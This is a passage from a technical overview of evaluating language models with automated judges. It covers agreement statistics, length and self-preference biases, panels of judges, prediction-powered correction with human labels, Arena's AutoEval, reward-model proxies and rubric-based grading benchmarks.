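In the last column, which leaves out about a third of the comparisons, GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. This is the study's best-known claim, but it doesn't hold for the other columns.

It may seem odd that GPT-4 agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, but this can happen if it tends to side with the majority. Suppose each person picks the more popular answer with probability q, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

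q² + (1 − q)²,

which is 81% when q is about 0.89. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would agree with a random person 89% of the time. If some comparisons are clearer than others, the maximum is slightly lower. GPT-4's 85% is therefore close to the most that any judge could achieve on these answers.

When people who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its verdict, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Perhaps the verdicts pointed them to things they had missed, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people of something wrong.

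Raw agreement can look impressive when one side usually wins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters chose independently, each with their usual share of verdicts for each side. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose a judge model and a person agree on 80 of 100 comparisons. If each picks A half the time, p_e is 0.5 and

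κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60.

If each picks A 90 times, p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and

κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ −0.11.

In the second case, the judge and the person both prefer A in 80 comparisons. Each prefers B in ten comparisons, but never the same ones, so the judge doesn't help find the cases where the person would choose B.

If p_e is the guessing rate of 33%, the MT-Bench figures that include ties give a kappa of about 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person and 0.45 between two people. Results from one test don't carry over to others, though. Bavaresco and colleagues compared judge models with human annotators across 20 language tasks and found that agreement varied widely with the dataset and the property being judged. They recommend checking a judge against people on the task at hand before relying on it.

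### Can wrong verdicts still give the right ranking?

A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank models correctly, as long as its errors cancel out. Han and Kim tested this on 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine models, using five judges that each saw every comparison in both orders. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, predicting that the judges' rankings would stay close to the human ranking even if individual verdicts differed from human ones.

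| Judge | Kappa with the human vote | Pairs of models in a different order from the human ranking, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

The kappas are much lower than in the MT-Bench study. Han and Kim used only human votes that picked a winner, so a judge's tie always counted as a disagreement, and 12% to 22% of verdicts were ties. Ties explain only part of the difference. Assuming left and right answers won about equally often, Flash-Lite matched the voter in roughly 70% of the verdicts where it picked a winner, and Luna in about 54%.

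The prediction about rankings failed. Two judges came close to the human ranking, but Luna's ranking differed from it on 15 pairs, compared with an average of 18 for a random order. Someone who had used only Luna would have had no way to notice that its ranking was so far from the human one.

The two judges closest to the voters were cheap models, while Opus, the most capable of Anthropic's three, disagreed with the voters on three times as many pairs as Haiku did. Han and Kim take this to mean that the cheap models' preferences resemble those of Arena's voters, which doesn't make their verdicts more correct. If Opus penalises a confident mistake that most voters overlook, its kappa goes down. Opus was also the most consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, so consistency is a poor sign of agreement with people.

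More verdicts would help only some of these judges. For 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to identify the model people preferred. Human votes are noisier, and eight of those pairs required 50 or more. The other three judges failed to settle on the human choice on 6 to 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts each. They were consistently biased away from the human choice, and a larger sample would only measure that bias more precisely.

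The study is small. A ranking of only nine models is rough, and random error could explain the differences for every judge. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing some of the results.

### Longer answers

Like voters, judge models often favor longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and lengthened them without adding information, by having GPT-4 reword each list and put the new version before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

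Padding is an extreme case, and sometimes a longer answer is better. When LMSYS told GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23% to 30% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and from 28% to 41% with Claude 3 Opus. Telling it to be chatty also made its answers longer but barely changed its win rate, which suggests that the judges were responding partly to the added detail.

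AlpacaEval's length control uses a regression, much like Arena's style control. In simplified form, it estimates

P(model beats baseline on prompt x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + c × L + d_x)),

where a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, L is the difference in length, rescaled so that extreme differences have a limited effect, and d_x adjusts for the prompt's difficulty. The evaluators then set L to zero and average the predicted chances over all prompts. Suppose a is −0.2, c is 1, L is 0.5 and d_x is zero. The model wins about 57% of comparisons as it stands, but would win only 45% if its answers were as short as the baseline's. Like style control, the adjustment can also remove credit that a longer answer deserved.

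Newer judges still favour longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, compared twelve judges with human annotators, and on most of its measures a majority of the judges favoured the longer answer more than people did. However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in Skywork, one of its four judges, and warns that a single figure for agreement with people hides such differences between judges.

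### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is harder to measure than length bias. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the evidence too limited to draw a conclusion.

When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge of Arena-Hard, many of the weaker models benefited because Claude was more lenient and seldom rated one answer much better than another. These early results were easy to misread as favouritism, since the scores of three Claude models rose by 11 to 17 points, but the score of Yi-34B, an unrelated model, rose by 23.5.

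In September 2026 Arena announced that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026 that visitors had already voted on, including some where the judge had written one of the answers. Most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. As worded, the 70% is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the same model as judge would choose them 68% of the time.

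A judge model may rate its own answers higher than voters do because they are better than voters realise, not because it is biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, which can't show which explanation is right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference judgements instead.

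Another approach is to compare judges with each other. *PRIMEAPE* calculates

(judge's preference − people's preference) − (control judges' preference − people's preference),

where each preference is for answers from a model related to the judge, and the control judges are six models that serve as a baseline. If everyone rates the same answers, people's preference cancels out, and the result shows how much more the judge likes its relative than other judges do. An answer that is simply good would appeal to the control judges too.

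Self-preference is also harder to measure on hard questions. A judge that got a question wrong may choose its own wrong answer because it rates that answer as correct, and it might have chosen the same mistake from any other model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, estimate that accounting for this could reduce the error in self-preference measurements by 89.6%.

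After such controls, the results differ from study to study:

- In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' answers on average, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference for any of the three models whose answers it used.
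- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank each other's medical conversations. On average a judge placed its own conversation 0.58 of a rank higher than the other judges did, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was 0.89. Opus was harsher on its own work than the others were, yet as its conversations improved, the share of comparisons in which it preferred its own answer rose from 51.6% to 88.4%.
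- In Han and Kim's study, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's models more than voters did. Haiku did the opposite, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models over those of OpenAI, which made it.

Some judges show self-preference in some settings, but an evaluator can't assume that all judges do, or to the same degree. The cause is uncertain. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that models favoured their own text more as training made them better at recognising it. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later work linked the effect to how familiar a text is to the judge, which would explain why it extends to related models.

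The obvious remedy is to bar judges from evaluating their own company's models, but this rules out many comparisons when a few companies make most of the strong models. Han and Kim would have lost 31% to 63% of their comparisons, depending on the judge. The rule also wouldn't have helped with Luna, which preferred a competitor.

### Where judges fail most

A judge that can't answer a question may not be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests this with pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. GPT-4o, using Arena-Hard's judging prompt, chose the correct answer 56.6% of the time. It scored 75.0% on mathematics but only 50.7% on knowledge questions, which is about chance. This weakness hardly shows on MT-Bench, where most questions are a matter of taste or easy for GPT-4.

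GPT-4o has long been out of date as a judge. Even in the original paper, it did much worse than o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning helps most when a judge can work out the answer itself, as in mathematics and code. Whether reasoning helps a judge predict people's tastes is less clear, given how Opus compared with Haiku on Arena's votes.

A language model is a less reliable judge when the models it compares are close in quality. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 and people agreed nearly 100% of the time when one model was far stronger, but only about 70% of the time when the two were evenly matched. This does little harm to a ranking of many models, because errors between near-equals move a model only a place or two. It is a bigger problem for a developer checking whether this week's version is better than last week's, because the only comparison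 available is a close one.

In specialist fields, evaluators often lack experts to check the judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, which evaluates an AI coach for dental hygiene, cites a study in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. The paper also notes that agreement depends on how expert the human raters are. A judge that agrees with laypeople about a medical answer may be making the same mistakes they do.

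### Panels of judges

If judges have different biases, a vote among several of them should cancel some out. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from different families instead of one large judge. The case for panels rests on independence. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, reach the right majority verdict in

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 89.6%

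of cases. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time and the panel just costs three times as much.

Judge models' errors are far from independent. In Han and Kim's study, the three cheap judges all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of the comparisons where each picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of those votes were probably careless, and competent judges would all disagree with a careless vote. But the majority vote of all five judges put four pairs of models in a different order from the human ranking, more than Haiku or Flash-Lite did alone. Han and Kim also cite a 2026 study by Kohli, in which panel members' errors were strongly correlated and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel. In Arena's study, voters agreed with a unanimous panel of twelve only 60.6% of the time.

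A second judge helps more when the first is unreliable. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, and seven of those conclusions were wrong. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Haiku shared, seven of eight were right, but 15 pairs were left without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong.

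Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, keep every judge but let the data decide how much each one counts. They add a factor γ for each judge k to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ_k(s_A − s_B)).

If A is one unit stronger than B, a judge with a γ of 2 prefers A 88% of the time, while a judge with a γ of 0.25 prefers A only 56% of the time. The fit estimates the models' strengths and each judge's γ together, and judges who barely distinguish between models have little influence on the result. In simulations where judges differed in γ, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model became more misleading as verdicts accumulated, because its confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong scores. The adjusted version's intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, as they should.

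The method needs no human votes, which is also its main limitation. Xu and colleagues stress that γ reflects how sharply a judge responds to differences along the judges' joint ranking, not how correct the judge is. If most of the judges favor longer answers, the one that does so most reliably may get the most weight.

### A test for replacing people

In 2025 Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test, a direct way to decide whether a judge model can replace human annotators. At least three people and the model label the same sample. The evaluator then leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the model's label or that person's is closer to the labels of the remaining people.

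Suppose three housing advisers and a model each rate 100 letters. To compare the model with the first adviser, the evaluator checks how well each one's ratings match those of the other two advisers. The model does at least as well as the adviser on 85 letters, and the adviser does at least as well as the model on 90, with ties counted for both. The model is slightly worse but much cheaper, so the test allows it a margin, which the evaluator sets in advance and makes larger when the human judges are expensive experts. With a margin of 10 points, the model needs to beat 80, and a statistical test checks that its 85 is above 80 by more than chance would explain. The evaluator repeats this for each adviser, and the model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

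This test is more sensible than requiring a fixed level of agreement, because the model only has to do about as well as one more person would. It also takes far fewer labels than having people judge everything. But a pass applies only to the kinds of tasks and people in the sample. If the three annotators all overlook the same legal error, a judge model that overlooks it too will pass.

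## How can automated and human verdicts be combined?

An evaluator can use a judge model and people together. Even a judge that fails the alternative annotator test can be useful if people check some of its verdicts and the evaluator corrects for the errors they find. The correction is simple, but it saves fewer human labels than one might expect.

### Correcting the judge's average

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any field where predictions are cheap and measurements are expensive, and tried it on data from astronomy, ecology and the census. With language models, it works like this:

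1. The judge gives a verdict on a large number of comparisons.
2. People and the judge both label a smaller number, drawn at random from the same source.
3. The evaluator takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between the people's verdicts and the judge's on the small set.

Let h be a person's verdict on a comparison (1 for model A, 0 for model B) and j the judge's verdict. If N comparisons go to the judge alone and n go to both,

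estimate = (average of j over the N) + (average of h − j over the n),

variance = Var(j) / N + Var(h − j) / n.

Suppose an automated judge prefers model A in 62% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 400 that people also label, the judge prefers A in 61% and people prefer it in 55%. The judge and the people disagree on 20% of these 400. The judge overrates A by six points, so subtracting those six points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 56%.

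The difference h − j is 0 when the two agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.06² ≈ 0.196. The variance of the estimate is

0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 + 0.196 / 400 ≈ 0.00051,

and its square root, the standard error, is about 2.3 points. The 400 human labels alone have a standard error of 2.5 points. People would have to label about 480 comparisons to get the same precision without the judge, so its 10,000 verdicts are worth about 80 human ones.

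With a worse judge, the correction can do harm. If the judge disagreed with people on 30% of comparisons, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did with Arena's voters in Han and Kim's study, the corrected estimate would be worth only about 320 labels, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic solved this problem in *PPI++* (2023) by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = people's average on the n + λ × (judge's average on the N − judge's average on the n).

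This form also makes it easier to see what the judge contributes. It preferred A slightly less often on the 400 comparisons than on the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 were a little unfavourable to A, so the estimate moves up from the people's 55%. The best weight is

λ = Cov(h, j) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(j)),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely the two verdicts move together. In the example λ is about 0.58.

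| Method | A's win rate | Standard error | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | 0.5 points, around the wrong value | – |
| People alone | 55% | 2.5 points | 400 |
| Corrected judge | 56% | 2.3 points | About 480 |
| Corrected judge, best weight | 55.6% | 2.0 points | About 600 |

The method makes no assumptions about how good the judge is, but it requires people to label a random sample of comparisons, not just the ones they find easy. The judge must also be independent of that sample, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out. If a developer rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with the 400 labels, the measured error will be too small.

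The correction also treats human verdicts as the truth. If an automated judge marks down a letter for a false legal claim that voters overlooked, the correction moves the result towards the voters' mistake.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects judges in a different way, using their rates of true and false positives. In the example, the judge prefers A in 87% of the comparisons where people do, and in 29% of those where people prefer B. If A's real win rate is w, the judge should prefer A in a share

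0.87w + 0.29(1 − w)

of all comparisons. Setting this equal to 62% gives a w of about 57%. This is convenient for an evaluator who already knows the judge's error rates, but those rates can change from one model to the next.

### The limit on what a judge can save

Correction matters most when the models under test are better than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an uncorrected judge can then reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge's own answers to a set of yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and every model under test gets right whatever the judge gets right, plus some questions that the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers is marked wrong, so the best model comes last. Real cases are less extreme. In their experiment, Llama 3 70B answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but using its answers as the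 key still badly scrambled the ranking of ten leading models, though it did not reverse it.

They also prove two limits on how much any correction can achieve. Both apply to yes-or-no verdicts, a random sample of human labels, and estimates that are right on average. The first limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. A judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

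1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the example, ρ is about 0.60, so the 400 human labels can never be equivalent to more than about 620. Ten times as many judge verdicts would add the equivalent of only about ten human labels.

The second limit explains the paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels. For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the 100 answers. At best, the judge catches all ten wrong answers and wrongly rejects ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, and it multiplies the value of the labels by only 1.8.

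This second limit doesn't cover the earlier example, where the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and A wins only 55% of comparisons. But doubling is hard in close contests too. For two evenly matched models and a judge that favours neither,

ρ = 2 × agreement − 1,

so the judge has to agree with people more than 85% of the time to double the value of their labels. GPT-4 managed 85% on MT-Bench, and only where both it and the person picked a winner. To make each label worth ten, a judge would need 97% agreement, which isn't possible when people agree with each other only 81% of the time.

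Agreement can also be misleading. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves a random 90% of its answers without reading them, the judge's verdicts will be correct on 82% of answers and its approval rate will match the model's accuracy. But its verdicts don't reduce the number of human labels needed, because their correlation with the human verdicts, ρ, is zero.

In Dorner and colleagues' main experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, judges stayed below the factor of two except when the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker LLaMA 2 7B. Having judges give their verdicts as probabilities helped a little. The researchers also cite work from 2018 that applied essentially the same correction to older automatic metrics and saved only about 10% of the labels, so judge models are an improvement on those metrics.

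Evaluators can do better than doubling if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if they have enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is a factor of four instead of two. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) suggests comparing automatic metrics by the number of human labels they save, which is more informative for a developer with a budget than a percentage of agreement.

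### When votes aren't a random sample

Votes on a site like Arena don't meet the method's first condition, because the site chooses which models to pair and may base that choice on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such votes. The extended method, PP-Rank, gives less weight to votes on pairs that come up often, as Arena's own ranking method does. The judge predicts how people would vote on every pair for a large pool of extra prompts, and PP-Rank uses the real votes to correct those predictions.

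PP-Rank also gives the judge a separate weight for each pair, so the judge's verdicts can count for some pairs and be ignored for others. This helps with rare pairs, whose few heavily weighted votes would otherwise make the scores unstable.

Rankings would benefit from the extra precision. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's possible ranks ranged from 1 to 29. In synthetic experiments, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision, because it let the evaluator choose cheaper comparisons more often.

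But Sargent and colleagues also prove that people have to keep voting. If the chance of asking people about a particular pair shrinks towards zero, then even with a good judge, no well-behaved method can reduce the error in that pair's win rate at the usual pace as votes accumulate. The proof assumes that people's preferences vary unpredictably, which they do.

PP-Rank requires every pair to keep some minimum chance of selection, the selection rule to eventually stabilize, and people's preferences to stay the same over time. Arena's voters have become harder to please, so the last condition holds only over fairly short periods.

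### AutoEval, Arena's automatic votes

On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a score before people have voted on it. It uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of its own votes. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the site then follows four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from live voting, along with an answer that another model gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
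3. The reward model scores both answers. The site turns the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new model's answer, which counts as a fractional vote.
4. The usual ranking method combines these votes with the human votes on other models.

This takes less than an hour. The leaderboard labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

AutoEval doesn't correct its scores the way prediction-powered inference does. Human votes determine the scores of the new model's rivals, but nobody measures the reward model's error on the new model until human votes on that model come in. If the new model has a trait that the reward model overrates, its first score will be too high.

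All the published evidence on AutoEval's accuracy comes from Arena's own tests. Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released after that. This design is sensible because the reward model couldn't have learned from votes on those models. Its ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and most scores fell well within the live scores' confidence intervals. In a test with more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes, so this accuracy is impressive if it holds up.

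Arena also claims that its reward model for text predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models do as prompted judges, but it doesn't say whether it means percentage points. Some advantage is to be expected, since the reward model was trained on Arena users' votes and the other models were only prompted.

### What a correlation of 0.98 can hide

The usual measure of rank correlation, Spearman's, is

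1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two lists. With 40 models, reversing the order of the top eight while leaving the other 32 in place gives a Σd² of 168 and a correlation of 0.984. A ranking can therefore be entirely wrong about the models most people are choosing between and still have a correlation above 0.98.

Arena's accuracy figures make such a reversal unlikely when the top models are far apart, but they are often close. On the image leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 3 June, only two of the ten gaps between neighbouring models in the top eleven exceeded 15 points, and five were 10 points or less. Arena points out that live votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other either. This is a fair defence of AutoEval, but it doesn't help someone choose between two such models.

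AutoEval is therefore well suited to the use Arena suggests, picking the most promising models from a large pool before paying for human votes. For that purpose, it doesn't matter if the third and fourth models are swapped.

### Checking the proxies

Reward models serve mainly to train other models, and a rank correlation may reveal little about how well they do that. Frick, Li and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models and letting people vote on the results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) presents their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. It has two parts:

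- **Human preferences.** The first part consists of 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes from 6,120 people on 20 models. A reward model does well if it prefers the answers that people preferred.
- **Correctness.** The second part has 2,555 prompts from fixed tests such as MATH and IFEval, each with 32 answers from the same model, some right and some wrong. A reward model does well if it prefers the right ones.

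The team then trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and its copy learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to a lower-scoring one. The team put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with a few models that hadn't had this training, and people cast 12,190 votes.

The untrained Llama scored 1178. Five of the trained copies did better, with the best at 1216, and four did slightly worse, though within the margin of error. The copy trained with the largest reward model, Nemotron-4 340B, came last.

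A reward model's accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of these results. Its rank correlation, which measures how closely its ranking of the 20 models matches people's, predicted almost nothing. One likely reason is that ranking 20 models is too easy a test. All eight judges and reward models that predicted more than 66% of the votes had rank correlations above 93%, although the best of them got nearly a third of the votes wrong. Errors on single answers cancel out in a ranking, but a language model trained with the reward model learns from each of them.

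A reward model's result in its weakest categories also predicted success better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suspect this is because training exploits any weakness in the reward model. Another of their tests, in which reward models picked the best of up to 32 answers to the same prompt, shows how this could happen. Adding more answers makes it more likely that one is correct, but also that the reward model overrates a wrong one. On programming tasks, many reward models picked worse answers when they had more to choose from.

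The benchmark's results correlated at 0.77 with the trained models' scores from human votes. With only nine reward models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also used only one base model and one training method, and picked the best of many measures after trying them all. The size of the correlation is therefore uncertain, but checking a proxy against people's judgments of the resulting models is the right test, and few developers have the resources to repeat it for every reward model.

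### Training and testing on related judges

A test becomes much less informative if developers have trained the model on a judge similar to the one that scores the test. Suppose differences in a reward model's scores come half from real quality and half from the use of headings, which is unrelated to quality. Training that raises a language model's score by 10 points will then raise its quality by only about 5. A second reward model trained on the same votes probably rewards headings too, so it will show a gain of nearly 10.

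This could easily happen without anyone trying to cheat. Any developer can train a reward model on the votes that Arena releases. In October 2026 Arena announced that it had trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on five million Arena votes, combined with rubrics, and that the model had risen to second place on Arena's live image leaderboard. People cast the votes on that leaderboard, so they did prefer the new images. The result doesn't show whether people who don't vote on Arena would prefer them too. If the only judge had been a reward model trained on the same votes, nobody could have told how much of the gain people would notice.

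Yang and colleagues warn of a slower version of this problem. As models and their evaluators adapt to each other, scores can keep rising while performance by independent standards stays flat or falls.

Developers can reduce the risk by testing with judges from another company and with human labels they never train on. But if two crowds both like long answers, reward models trained on their separate votes will have the same bias. To find that bias, developers need a different kind of evidence, such as the results of running the code or an expert's check of the facts.

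### Dividing the work

How much to rely on people rather than automated judges should depend first on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer who wants to cut 50 versions of a model down to five can use a judge, since wrongly dropping one good version does little harm. People can then compare the five. Before releasing a model that gives tenants legal advice, a developer should have qualified people label a random sample of its answers. Measuring a win rate to within two percentage points would take about 2,500 human labels, or about 1,700 with the help of the judge from the first example.

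A random sample is a poor way to find rare but serious errors. If one answer in a thousand tells a tenant to do something illegal, there is a 67% chance that a sample of 400 contains no such answer. An automated judge can search all 10,000 answers and pass the suspicious ones to a lawyer. The evaluator should keep the lawyer's labels for these answers out of the sample that corrects the judge, because the answers weren't chosen at random.

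How hard an answer is to judge also matters, for people as well as judge models. If a program can check the answer, neither is needed. If anyone can recognise a good answer, as with the tone of an email, ordinary users are the right people to ask, and a judge model can supplement their votes. If only specialists can tell, public votes have the same weakness as a judge model's verdicts. Dorner and colleagues note that their limits apply to any biased evaluator, including badly instructed crowd workers. An evaluator can therefore treat crowd votes like a judge model's verdicts and correct them with a small number of expert labels.

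However, new expert labels are hard to get. *EuroExec* (2026) used human experts to test how well models handle executives' decisions. It warns that adding newer models will become harder as the organisers lose access to those experts, and that a different group of experts would produce different results.

This is a serious problem when models change every few months, because a correction measured on last year's model may be wrong for this year's. People's standards also shift. Someone who can afford 1,200 expert labels a year should usually spread them out, with perhaps 100 a month on whichever models are current. Each month's win rate will then have a standard error of about five points, or four with a good judge. That is too large an error to separate closely matched models, but it still lets evaluators notice when the judge's verdicts have stopped matching people's.

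## Can written criteria make open-ended answers gradable?

Expert labels are scarce partly because experts have to read every new answer. A rubric lets experts do most of their work once, before any model has answered. Grading is then easy to repeat, but the quality of the criteria limits the quality of the scores.

### From criteria to a score

Rubric grading usually takes four steps:

1. Experts write a task and a list of criteria for answers to it.
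2. They give each criterion points, with more for important ones and negative points for faults.
3. A person or judge model marks each criterion as met or not met. For a fault, "met" means that the answer has it.
4. A program adds up the points and divides by the sum of the positive points.

Suppose a runner writes, "My knee has been hot and swollen since yesterday and I have a fever. Can I still do my long run?" A model answers that the joint is infected and that the runner must not run on it and should see a doctor today.

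| Criterion | Points | Met? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the runner to see a doctor the same day | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Asks about recent injuries or operations | +5 | No | 0 |
| Advises against running | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Presents a diagnosis as certain | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer gets 7 of 20 possible points, or 35%. A second answer that asks about injuries and advises against running but never mentions a doctor would get 10 points, or 50%, although only the first might save the joint. Adding up points lets minor merits make up for a serious omission.

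### WildBench's checklists

Early rubrics did not assign points to their criteria. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,024 difficult requests from real users, taken from the WildChat conversations. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted a checklist of five to ten questions for each request, and people reviewed the checklists. One user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with ancient Indian historical references. The paper prints six checklist questions for this request. Five restate the user's instructions, and the sixth is whether the essay has a clear and logical structure.

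A judge model reads the checklist, describes the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. It can also compare the answer with one from a baseline model. The checklist guides the judge, but the verdict isn't calculated from the individual questions. WildBench's scores predicted Arena's vote-based ratings well, with a correlation of 0.95, against 0.91 for Arena-Hard. But a checklist that mostly repeats the request adds little that the user didn't already know to ask for.

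### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria written by physicians to grade answers about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 marks the answers.

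To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians grade answers against 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 60,896 of these physician grades, covering 29,511 answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians scored 0.709, where 1 would be a perfect match. The 2026 paper repeated the test and got 0.707.

It is harder to tell if 0.709 is good enough, because the physicians also disagreed with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements had no majority to settle them. The check also covers only the consensus criteria. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, 85% of the criteria were physician-written and specific to individual conversations.

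### Passing every criterion

Some evaluators refuse partial credit to prevent trade-offs between criteria. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than a minimum number, which physicians helped set. GDP.pdf, a 2026 benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests whether models can work with long professional documents. It is stricter and requires an answer to meet every criterion. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the benchmark as having 100 tasks in ten professional fields, based on 4,592 pages of PDFs, with 1,275 criteria in all. Each model attempts every task five times.

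The tasks average about 13 criteria each. If a model met each criterion independently 91% of the time, it would meet all of them on only 30% of the tasks. At 95%, it would do so on 52%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 27%.

The rule works only if every criterion matters. If one of the 13 is trivial or mistaken, a usable answer can fail the whole task for missing it.

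### GDPval, where professionals compare finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relies on the graders' overall judgement instead of a sum of points. It covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. The average task takes an expert seven hours. In one task, the model has to produce an illustrated manual for a golf club's concierges from notes and screenshots.

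Another expert in the same occupation receives the request along with a professional's work and a model's work, both unlabeled, then ranks them and explains the ranking. Rubrics may still play some part, since Axios reported in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that the graders used detailed ones. But the result is a preference, so a grader can reward a good idea that nobody listed in a rubric.

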